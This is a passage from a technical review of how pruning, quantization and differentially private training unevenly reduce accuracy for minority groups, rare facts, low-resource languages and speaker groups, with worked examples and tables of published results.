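A more specific version of this explanation is that magnitude pruning removes the weights for rare cases first. Weight decay is one reason to expect this. It pushes each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size, and at the end of training this push balances the weight's benefit to the average loss. The algebra of Good and colleagues then implies that removing a weight w raises the average loss by about εw², where ε is the strength of the decay.

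In the 90/10 case, if one weight is useful only to the majority and another of equal size is useful only to the minority, removing either raises the average loss by εw². But removing the majority's weight raises the loss on each majority example by about 1.1εw², while removing the minority's weight raises the loss on each minority example by 10εw², nine times as much. Magnitude pruning treats the two weights as equally unimportant. This calculation predicts which group will lose more, which gradient length alone cannot do, but it assumes that each weight helps only one group and ignores curvature.

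*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) investigated where a network stores what it learns about minority examples. It used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. In a trained ResNet-50, the researchers zeroed the one to three channels (sets of weights that each detect a feature) with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for minority groups, but by only about 2 for majority groups. Accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable.

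The network had therefore stored some of what it memorized about minority images in its largest weights, which magnitude pruning removes last. This counts against the idea that rare cases depend mainly on small weights, though small weights may matter too. The network was also only 48% and 70% accurate on the minority groups' training images, compared with over 97% for the majority groups. Many minority images may have been near the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could change the prediction.

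### Evidence from networks of different sizes

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks did worse on minority groups under one training method. This is the opposite of what we would expect if spare weights serve rare cases. They trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA and weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

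The researchers attribute this to large networks favouring whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training images, and the true feature, which is harder to read, gives the right label for 900. A network has to memorize 50 exceptions if it uses the shortcut and 100 if it uses the true feature. A large network can fit every image either way, so it tends to use the shortcut and then fails on new minority images. A small network cannot memorize all the exceptions, so the weighted loss pushes it towards the true feature.

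Simulations supported this account. Larger models no longer harmed the worst-performing group when the researchers made the groups equal in size or removed the shortcut. On CelebA, they discarded images until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training data. Larger networks then did better on the worst group, and its error fell to 15.1%. So extra capacity can help or harm a minority group, depending on the balance of the training data.

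Pruning usually follows ordinary training, without extra weight for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that such training produced high worst-group error at every network size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more widely, using several families of image networks and the language model BERT. Increasing network size did not raise worst-group error in any experiment. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

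Later studies found that the benefit of size depends on other choices. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million weights. When they balanced the classes by a suitable method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, with gains of up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, greater size made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared networks with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger networks tended to do slightly better overall, but not consistently for the worst-off group.

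*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text descriptions, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. For worst-group accuracy, the correlation with size was 0.48 on CelebA, where gender is the only misleading attribute, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. When models differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so greater size was not reliably harmful. The amount of training data was a better predictor of worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of 0.41.

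These results make a simple capacity explanation unlikely, because extra weights do not reliably help minority groups. But they test pruning only indirectly, since a small network trained from scratch can reach a different solution from a large network pruned after training. Most of these datasets also contain a shortcut that works for the majority. Extra capacity might help more where a rare disease has its own distinctive signs.

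### Repairs as tests of the cause

If large gradients and high curvature cause the harm, making them equal across groups should reduce it. Tran and colleagues tried training with this requirement, but computing every group's gradient and curvature took more than ten times as long as a simpler method, which penalizes any difference between a group's average loss and the overall average loss. In an unpruned network trained on UTKFace, the penalty also made the groups' gradient norms and distances from the decision boundary more similar.

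The penalty usually narrowed accuracy gaps in pruned networks, but not always, and it sometimes greatly reduced overall accuracy. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. At 90% sparsity, applying the penalty after pruning cut the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% sparsity, the penalty slightly widened the gap, from 15.2 to 16.3 points. Without the penalty, the gap was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 at 90%, so heavier pruning had not widened it.

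The penalty's successes do not show why pruning harms some groups more than others, because equalizing losses changes errors, gradients and curvature together, and giving a neglected group more weight might help it for many reasons. Hashemizadeh, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) add in *Balancing Act* that the penalty ignores how well the unpruned network did on each group. It can therefore reduce a gap that pruning did not create.

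They instead limit each group's accuracy drop from pruning to the overall drop plus a small tolerance, such as two percentage points. During retraining, a group that exceeds the limit gets more weight in the loss until its drop is back within the limit. The table compares ordinary retraining with this method. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy changes of the most and least harmed groups.

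| Task and sparsity | Retraining | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classes, 92.5% | Ordinary | 3.7 | 26.2 |
| | With limits | 2.4 | 25.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 90% | Ordinary | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| | With limits | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 92.5% | Ordinary | 34.2 | 8.8 |
| | With limits | 3.8 | 10.8 |

The limits worked on the training images but made little consistent difference on new ones. Most of the changes on new images were no larger than the variation between training runs.

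Chance probably accounts for much of the large CIFAR-100 figure, which is the gap between the most and least harmed of 100 classes, each with only 100 test images. If pruning changed at random whether the network was right on a fifth of the images, this gap would typically be about 22 points. The UTKFace results are better evidence because they cover only ten groups.

Other repairs choose weights with groups in mind. *FairGRAPE* (2022) scores how important each weight is to each group, then chooses which weights to keep so that all groups lose similar shares of their total scores. Hashemizadeh and colleagues compared its published results with their own at 99% sparsity on FairFace, another set of face photographs. On new images, the change in accuracy differed between the most and least harmed groups by 15.9 points with FairGRAPE and by 4.2 with ordinary pruning and retraining, at almost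 the same overall accuracy. Differences in training may have contributed, since they did not rerun FairGRAPE. *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* (2023) proposes choosing which weights to remove and training the rest in a single process with fairness constraints. Iofinova and colleagues leave the pruned network unchanged and override some of its decisions on images especially prone to biased predictions.

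Repairs that work only on training data are also common outside pruning. Cherepanova and colleagues penalized differences in loss between men and women in a face recognition network, which narrowed the gap on the training photographs but barely changed it on new faces. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the difference between fairness on training data and on new data depends on both the data and the training algorithm.

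The UTKFace results may explain why equalizing accuracy on training images did so little for new ones. After ordinary retraining at 92.5% sparsity, one group's training accuracy had fallen about 31 points more than overall training accuracy, but on new faces the largest such difference was under 4 points. The unpruned network had probably memorized many training photographs from small groups, and the pruned network no longer fitted them. Losing them would greatly reduce training accuracy, but would matter less for new faces if the network had learned little from them that applied to other people. When You et al. removed a few large channels, accuracy on minority groups likewise fell mainly on the training images.

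## Compressed language and speech models

Most of the pruned networks described so far had tens of millions of weights or fewer, so retraining them after each cut was practical. Large language models have billions, and retraining them takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore usually compress them after training, in a single pass and without retraining.

Compressed language and speech models often use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A weight that normally takes 16 bits may get only 4, which allows at most 16 values. In a common scheme, each group of 128 weights shares a step size equal to the group's largest absolute weight divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.35, the step is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10.

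Compressing a language model can take only minutes. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method, to shrink Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, from 15 to 5.4 gigabytes in ten minutes. They removed half of the weights in about four minutes with SparseGPT, a pruning method. By comparison, they estimate that training a smaller model to imitate the large one took at least 120 hours on about 256 processors.

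### How GPTQ and SparseGPT choose their changes

Both methods need a small sample of text, called calibration data. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, followed common practice and used web text from the C4 collection. They used 128 passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for quantization and 32 passages for pruning.

The methods work through the model one layer at a time and try to keep each layer's outputs on this text the same. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, write out the quantity that GPTQ minimizes. If W is a layer's table of weights, W′ is the compressed table, and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text, then:

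reconstruction error = ‖WX − W′X‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the layer's old and new outputs. GPTQ reduces it as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Calculate from these inputs which features tend to occur together.
3. Round one column of weights to the allowed values.
4. Adjust the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
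5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every column has been rounded.

SparseGPT sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. It scores each weight by estimating how much removing it would raise the reconstruction error after the other weights have adjusted, then removes the weights with the lowest scores (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026, *Debias-SparseGPT*). Unlike magnitude pruning, it can therefore keep a small weight that matters and remove a larger one that others can replace.

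The adjustments work only for text that resembles the calibration data. Suppose an output is the sum of two features, the first weighted by 0.3 and the second by 0.5, and the features always have equal values in the calibration text. SparseGPT can set the first weight to zero and raise the second to 0.8. When both features equal 1, the output is 0.8 before and after pruning. But when the first feature equals 1 and the second equals 0, the output drops from 0.3 to 0.

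Wanda, a simpler pruning method, multiplies each weight's size by the size of its inputs on the calibration text and removes the weights with the lowest products. If a weight's input is almost always zero in that text, Wanda will remove the weight even if it is essential for another dialect or subject.

An experiment by von Rad and colleagues shows how much the choice of calibration text can matter. After SparseGPT removed half of Llama's weights using C4 as the calibration text, the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 76.8% to 36.9%. With math and science questions instead, it fell only to 55%. Switching to these questions gave no consistent benefit for AWQ, another 4-bit quantization method. The switch also cut the accuracy of a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 80% to 55% on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

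This suggests that compression should most harm whatever is rare in the calibration text. The evidence on facts, languages and speakers only partly supports this prediction.

### Common and rare facts

Wu and colleagues tested whether compression removes rare knowledge first. They applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three language models with 8 or 9 billion weights, using 35 settings per model. They then asked the models about 14,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. They divided the questions into equal thirds by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had received, so the groups in this study are groups of facts, not of people.

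The uncompressed Llama model was about 30 percentage points more accurate on the most popular third than on the other two. To compare losses, the researchers calculated each group's retention, which is its accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before.

The least popular third of facts had higher retention than the model as a whole in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and setting. The most popular third had lower retention than the whole in 92. Since popular facts also started with higher accuracy, they generally lost more in percentage points. This reverses the usual pattern on both measures.

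With most 4-bit quantization, each group's retention stayed within about 5 points of the model's overall retention, but when pruning removed half of the weights, retention for the least popular third was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure.

The result was weaker on a second set of 18,171 questions, where the least popular group had higher retention than the most popular in 82 of 105 combinations. One untested explanation is that models answer questions about obscure subjects correctly mainly when the answer is easy to guess, such as a common occupation. A compressed model could still make that guess after losing more specific knowledge.

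Llama's overall accuracy changed little under 4-bit GPTQ, but it wrongly answered 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of its previously wrong answers must therefore have become right.

Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in these newly wrong answers. They averaged the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of each answer, then rescaled the average so that answers with a confidence of, say, 0.6 would be right about 60% of the time. The median confidence was 0.50 for the least popular facts and 0.60 for the most popular. A system that withheld answers with confidence below 0.5 would still give at least half of these wrong answers.

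However, the difference between popular and unpopular facts was not reliable. Across all models and settings, confidence in newly wrong PopQA answers was higher for popular facts in only 55 of 105 cases. Heavier compression also did not always reduce confidence. Confidence dropped to about 0.03 under 2-bit GPTQ, but at that setting the model had lost 97% of its correct answers.

### Languages with less training text

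von Rad and colleagues tested the same kind of multiple-choice questions in ten high-resource languages, for which plenty of text exists, and five low-resource ones: Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. They compared retention and found no consistent extra loss for the low-resource languages. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, retention was 75% for high-resource languages and 67% for low-resource ones. When it removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster, the figures were 54% and 59%.

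Retention can mislead here because each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. A model with an original accuracy of 47% in a language would still retain over half of it after losing all knowledge of that language. The last two columns of the table show retention calculated after subtracting 25 points from each accuracy.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Retention above chance, high-resource | Retention above chance, low-resource |
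|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 60.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 57.9% | 46.9% | 93% | 98% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 52.2% | 43.7% | 77% | 83% |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 50.2% | 37.4% | 71% | 55% |
| Wanda, half removed | 45.1% | 31.8% | 57% | 30% |
| Wanda, two of every four removed | 32.5% | 28.2% | 21% | 14% |

On this measure, pruning harmed low-resource languages more than high-resource ones, and quantization did the reverse. In percentage points, however, removing half of the weights lowered both groups' scores about equally. The two groups' results were closer for Qwen-2.5-7B, where ordinary retention differed by at most three points under any method.

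### Speech recognition by ethnicity, gender and accent

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied demographic groups directly in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. In their speech recognition system, an encoder from the speech model Whisper turned sound into numerical features, and a small connecting network translated these features for a language model, which wrote the transcript. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and each time retrained the connecting network on 100 hours of English speech from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

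They tested the system on 26,417 recordings from Fair-Speech, which includes speakers from seven ethnic groups. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table gives results for four of the groups, using Whisper's largest encoder, which has 32 layers. The last column shows results with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the language model.

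| Speakers | Unpruned | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed | 8 removed, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% | 22.2% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% | 26.2% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

Removing two layers slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers. Kolluri and colleagues report this rise as statistically significant, but they trained each system only once, so such a small change could come from chance variation between training runs.

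Removing eight layers had a much larger effect, raising the error rate by 23.8 percentage points for Black speakers, 12.8 for Asian speakers and 11.1 for White speakers. The proportional increases were similar for Black and Asian speakers, at 87% and 93%, and smaller for White speakers, at 54%. Pruning therefore hurt Black speakers more than White speakers on both measures, but more than Asian speakers only in percentage points.

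These results do not show that Black speakers fared worse because they were a minority in the training data. Black speakers supplied the most recordings in the test set, and the study does not report their share of Whisper's training data.

The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men faring worse. The gap between age groups narrowed because the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error rate, lost the least accuracy. The gap between low-income and affluent speakers grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points but shrank as a ratio.

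LoRA lowered error rates for every group, but not equally. With eight layers removed, it lowered the rate by 5.9 points for White speakers, 4.3 for Asian speakers and 1.7 for Black speakers. It also improved the unpruned system, so some of this gain did not come from repairing pruning damage. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers by 11 points without LoRA and by 13.8 points with it. The researchers trained LoRA on Common Voice without group information, so nothing in the training favored the speakers with the highest error rates.

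On recordings from Common Voice itself, removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for US accents and from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents. The gap grew from 4.7 to 7 percentage points, but the ratio of the two error rates stayed at about 1.4. Among Dutch speakers, the ratio of error rates between Belgian and Netherlands accents also changed little.

### Why tests of stereotypes disagree

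Many fairness studies of compressed language models test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, makes unsupported assumptions about people, or favors one group in a decision. These tests do not measure accuracy by group. A model could become less accurate for a group without any change in its test scores, and the scores could also change when accuracy does not.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, applied seven quantization settings to four models and found that conclusions about bias could depend on the type of test. One type measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, so 50% means no overall preference. For a Llama model trained for step-by-step reasoning, 3-bit quantization lowered this score from 72% to 62%, an apparent improvement.

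By contrast, the models' written answers often showed more bias after compression. Some questions in BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, give too little information to choose between two people. On these, 3-bit quantization raised the ordinary Llama model's bias score from 3.8 to 13, where zero means no tendency towards stereotyped answers. Quantization lowered the probabilities of both stereotyped sentences and their opposites, and the researchers conclude that the probability scores improved because the models became less certain, not because they became less biased.

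One of their tests does measure accuracy by group, comparing how accurately a model identifies which person in a sentence a male or female pronoun refers to. Quantization generally changed the accuracy gap between male and female pronouns by less than three points, even though 3-bit quantization cut Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 63% to 43%.

The effect of compression on bias also depends on the base model. The 3-bit method that more than tripled Llama's bias score on BBQ left a Qwen model's score unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that pruning 70% of weights with Wanda reduced one measure of stereotyping by 12.9 points for Llama but raised it by 11.1 for Gemma. Both models had lost most of their abilities at that level of pruning, so the scores may partly reflect random answers.

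Some of the disagreement probably comes from small tests. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models to predict people's incomes and compared how often they predicted a high income for men and for women. The difference for Llama was 6.1 points before compression, 0.2 under 4-bit GPTQ and 13.8 under 8-bit GPTQ. The test has only 200 prompts, and it would be odd if 8-bit compression, which is milder, had the greater effect.

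Averages across groups can also hide opposite changes. In one test by Wu and colleagues, 3-bit quantization increased Llama's preference for stereotyped sentences by about 6 points for male pronouns and reduced it by about 4 for female pronouns, while the overall score hardly changed. They also report a 53-point drop for sentences about secretaries under SparseGPT. That figure is less reliable because it is the largest change among many occupations and settings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 78 points.

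A model's general performance is a poor guide to its scores on fairness tests. von Rad and colleagues combined tests of stereotypes, insults and preferences into a fairness score, and found no significant correlation between that score and how much performance 17 compressed models retained. AWQ preserved almost all of Llama's factual knowledge but only 68% of its fairness score, while for Qwen it preserved both.

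### Fair-GPTQ and Debias-SparseGPT

Both repairs change what the compression method tries to preserve. They use pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as a claim that women cannot drive and the same claim about men. Fair-GPTQ adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, where X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences and α sets the strength:

penalty = α × ‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

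The penalty is smallest when the compressed layer produces the same output for both sentences. Debias-SparseGPT instead penalizes any change in the difference between the two outputs, to preserve how the original model handles the pair.

The table gives accuracy on UnQover, whose questions contain too little information to choose between people from different groups, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Fair-GPTQ used 4-bit quantization, and Debias-SparseGPT removed a quarter of the weights.

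| Repair | Model | Uncompressed | Ordinary compression | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-GPTQ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Fair-GPTQ | Mistral-7B | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| Fair-GPTQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | Vicuna-7B | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |

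The repairs usually helped, but some of the gains are hard to interpret. A model can score higher on UnQover just by answering "unknown" more often. The Llama model compressed with Debias-SparseGPT also scored twice as high as the uncompressed model, although the method's penalty is meant only to prevent changes. On BBQ, Debias-SparseGPT scored 70.7%, compared with 67.1% for SparseGPT and 76.4% without compression.

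Proskurina and colleagues also tested Fair-GPTQ on questions that contain enough information to answer them. For OPT-6.7B, an older language model, the bias score fell from 10.9 to 4.2 for nationality but rose for disability and race. Fair-GPTQ also lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school science questions, from 78.5% under GPTQ to 75.1%. The strength of the penalty, α, has to be chosen carefully, since raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the same model's UnQover score from 75% to 40%. Proskurina and colleagues found that Debias-SparseGPT had little effect on general performance at this level of pruning, and it slightly raised Llama's score on a broad knowledge test, from 59.1% to 59.8%.

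Both repairs target stereotypes, so success on these tests does not mean that a compressed model will process a neglected dialect or language more accurately. A more direct approach would be to add text in that dialect or language to the calibration data. Von Rad and colleagues cite earlier research in which adjusting the calibration data improved compressed models' performance across languages.

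## How private training weakens a small group's influence

Developers usually compress a model after training it, whereas differential privacy changes the training itself, so that nobody who studies the finished model can tell with much confidence whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This protection matters most for sensitive records such as medical histories.

A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and for any set R of possible models:

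P(model in R, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in R, without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The probabilities come from random choices during training, and δ is a small extra allowance, often one in a million. Suppose R contains every model that would refuse Anna a loan, and training without Anna's record produces such a model 10% of the time. If ε is 0.1, adding the record can raise that figure to about 11% at most. If ε is 1, the limit is 27%. Many experiments use larger values. At an ε of 6.23, e^ε is about 500, so the formula rules out almost nothing in this example. The formula gives a worst-case limit, though, and the real change may be much smaller.

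The guarantee also covers people whose records resemble nobody else's. A private model cannot learn much from such a record, even if it is the only example of a rare condition. Theorists have proved that this limits the accuracy of every private method on some data.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes the ordinary gradient step in two ways. It limits the length of each example's gradient, and it adds noise:

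1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length S. If its length |g| is greater than S, multiply it by S/|g|.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every entry of the sum, using a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation z × S.
6. Divide the result by the batch size and take a step in the opposite direction.

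In one line:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The clipped gradient points the same way but contributes a fifth as much to the sum.

Privacy requires both clipping and noise. Without clipping, one unusual example could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could hide it. Clipping limits the shift from adding or removing one example to S, so noise proportional to S can mask it. A larger noise multiplier z masks it better. Every step reveals a little more about the data, so ε grows with the number of steps, and developers cannot simply train for longer to make up for the noise.

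### How clipping shifts the balance between groups

A model with one adjustable number, θ, shows what clipping does to a small group. Ninety people have the value 0 and ten have the value 10. Training fits θ to all of them, and the loss for a person with value x is half the squared distance between θ and x, so that person's gradient is θ − x.

Ordinary training settles at the average, 1.0. At that point, each of the 90 people pulls θ down with a force of 1 and each of the ten pulls it up with a force of 9, so both totals are 90.

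If every gradient is clipped to a length of 1, each of the ten minority examples can pull with a force of at most 1, so their total pull falls from 90 to 10. The estimate then drops until the majority's total pull, 90 × θ, is also 10, at θ ≈ 0.11.

| | Ordinary training | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of θ | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Majority loss | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Minority loss | 40.5 | 48.9 |
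| Average loss | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Clipping has made the majority better off and the minority worse off before any noise is added. Raising the clipping limit to 9 would bring θ back to 1.0, but the noise would have to be nine times as large to give the same privacy.

The minority loses influence here because its gradients are long. Its small size alone would not cause the loss. If the ten people had the value 1, ordinary training would settle at 0.1, where no gradient would be longer than 0.9, so clipping would change nothing.

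### Why noise costs a small group more

In this example, noise that makes θ vary randomly around its average raises expected loss by half the variance in both groups.

Noise affects the groups differently when they depend on different weights. Suppose the 90 people depend on one weight and the ten on another, with the same kind of loss as before and no clipping. Each step adds equally large noise to both weights. When noise moves a weight away from its best value, the gradient pulls it back, but 90 people contribute to that gradient for the first weight and only ten for the second. With a small learning rate, the minority's weight therefore varies around its best value with nine times the variance of the majority's weight, and noise raises each minority member's loss nine times as much as each majority member's.

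Clipping makes this worse. Without clipping, an example's gradient for a weight grows as the weight moves further from its best value. Clipping caps each example's gradient at S, so the minority's examples do less to correct the damage from noise.

### A rare digit under clipping and noise

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, each batch held only two or three images of the rare "8", compared with about 28 of a common digit. With the clipping bound S set to 1, the gradients from the eights could add up to a length of at most two or three in each step. The noise added for each of the network's 431,000 weights had a standard deviation of 0.8.

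The researchers also tested clipping and noise separately. The last column gives the norm of the average gradient for "8" early and later in training.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Gradient norm for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 12, then below 1 |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116, then below 20 |
| Noise only | 93% | High, then a quick fall |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 170, then 110 |

Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on "8" by four points when used alone, but by 20 points together. The gradient norms suggest that with noise alone, the gradients for "8" could grow long enough to outweigh the noise, while with clipping alone, short gradients could still gradually adjust the weights that other digits did not use. With both, the gradient norm for "8" was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, so the network was far from fitting the digit, but clipping kept it from using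 that long gradient. The norm for common digits fell from 23 to 11, and accuracy on "2" dropped only from 99% to 98%.

The researchers chose "8" because the ordinary model missed it more often than any other digit, so the class was relatively hard as well as small. The accuracy gap between "8" and "2" stayed at 20 points or more at every privacy level they tried. With only 50 images of "8", the private network could not learn the digit at all when ε was below 10.

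The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) also cut "8" to about 500 images and trained at a similar ε, 5.9, but they used a smaller network and a lower learning rate. Private training reduced their accuracy on "8" from 84% to 26%, a loss of 58 points instead of 20.

### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit posts

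Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in more realistic tasks, but some of their datasets make the results hard to interpret. In their gender classification experiment, private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, but the few darker-skinned ones came from UTKFace. The two sets of images may therefore have differed in framing, lighting or image quality as well as skin colour. The private model might have done worse on any images from a rarely seen source.

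A second experiment with faces avoided this problem by taking all 60,000 photographs from Diversity in Faces. The model predicted age, and the researchers compared 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most where the ordinary model was already weak. However, age was both the label and part of how the groups were defined, so if the private model guessed common ages more often, accuracy would fall for uncommon ages whatever the person's gender or skin colour.

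The researchers trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private model learned too slowly, so they made the task easier by adding a special emoji, which indicated both sentiment and dialect, to 90% of the tweets. All models then classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private models lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one on the African-American English tweets.

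A model could solve this task by learning what each emoji meant, without understanding either dialect. It had about 27,000 examples of each emoji in the larger group but only about 450 of each in the smaller one. The experiment is good evidence that private training makes rare signals harder to learn, but weak evidence about how a private model handles African-American English.

In the species experiment, a network sorted 60,000 nature photographs into eight broad classes, ranging from 20,574 images of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At an ε of 4.67, private training almost matched ordinary training on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models classified them well despite fairly few images. Each private pass through the data took 3.5 hours, while 30 ordinary passes took 8 hours in total, so the researchers completed only one full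 private run.

In the Reddit experiment, a model predicted the next word in posts by 80,000 users. It was trained with federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's own text and a server combines the changes. Private training here clips each user's whole update instead of each example's gradient. Private and ordinary models had almost the same overall accuracy, just over 18%, but the private ones predicted a smaller variety of words.

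The effect on users depended, sometimes unexpectedly, on the size of their vocabulary. Private training reduced accuracy for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, made little difference for those with larger vocabularies, and greatly improved accuracy for those with extremely small ones. The last group mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single marker for unknown words, and a model that favours the most common words predicts this marker easily.

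The noise multiplier in this experiment was only about 0.01, compared with 0.8 for the digits, so the privacy guarantee was very weak. Clipping probably caused most of the difference. Users who wrote only common words produced short updates, which were not clipped and reinforced each other. More varied writing produced longer updates, which lost much of their influence when clipped.

### Unequal losses in groups of equal size

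A group does not have to be small to lose more accuracy. Esipova and colleagues compared ordinary training with DP-SGD on four datasets, two of which had equal numbers of men and women. On Adult, a set of US census records, the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. On Dutch, a set of census records from the Netherlands, it predicts whether a person has a high- or low-level occupation. On CelebA, it predicts gender, and the groups are people with and without glasses. The figures are averages of five runs.

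| Dataset and group | Share of data | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | Loss in points | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, "2" | 11% | 98.0% | 89.0% | 9 | 5.5 |
| Digits, "8" | 1% | 84.3% | 26.3% | 58 | 4.7 |
| CelebA, no glasses | 93% | 95.8% | 86.5% | 9 | 3.2 |
| CelebA, glasses | 7% | 89.7% | 74.0% | 16 | 2.5 |
| Adult, women | 50% | 92.2% | 88.5% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Adult, men | 50% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 11 | 1.5 |
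| Dutch, women | 50% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dutch, men | 50% | 79.9% | 76.0% | 4 | 1.2 |

In every dataset, including the two with groups of equal size, private training lowered accuracy by more percentage points for the group that was already less accurate. However, errors grew by a smaller factor for "8" than for "2", and for people with glasses than for people without. For "8", this is partly because its error rate started at 15.7% and could not have grown more than about sixfold. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's version of the experiment, "8" did worse on both measures, because its error rose from 3% to 23% while the error on "2" rose from 1% to 2%.

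### Which groups lose most from clipping and noise

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, calculated how much clipping and noise each add to a group's loss in a single step. They used a Taylor expansion, the same tool that later helped explain pruning. The main effect of clipping is:

added loss from clipping ≈ learning rate × group gradient · (average gradient − average clipped gradient)

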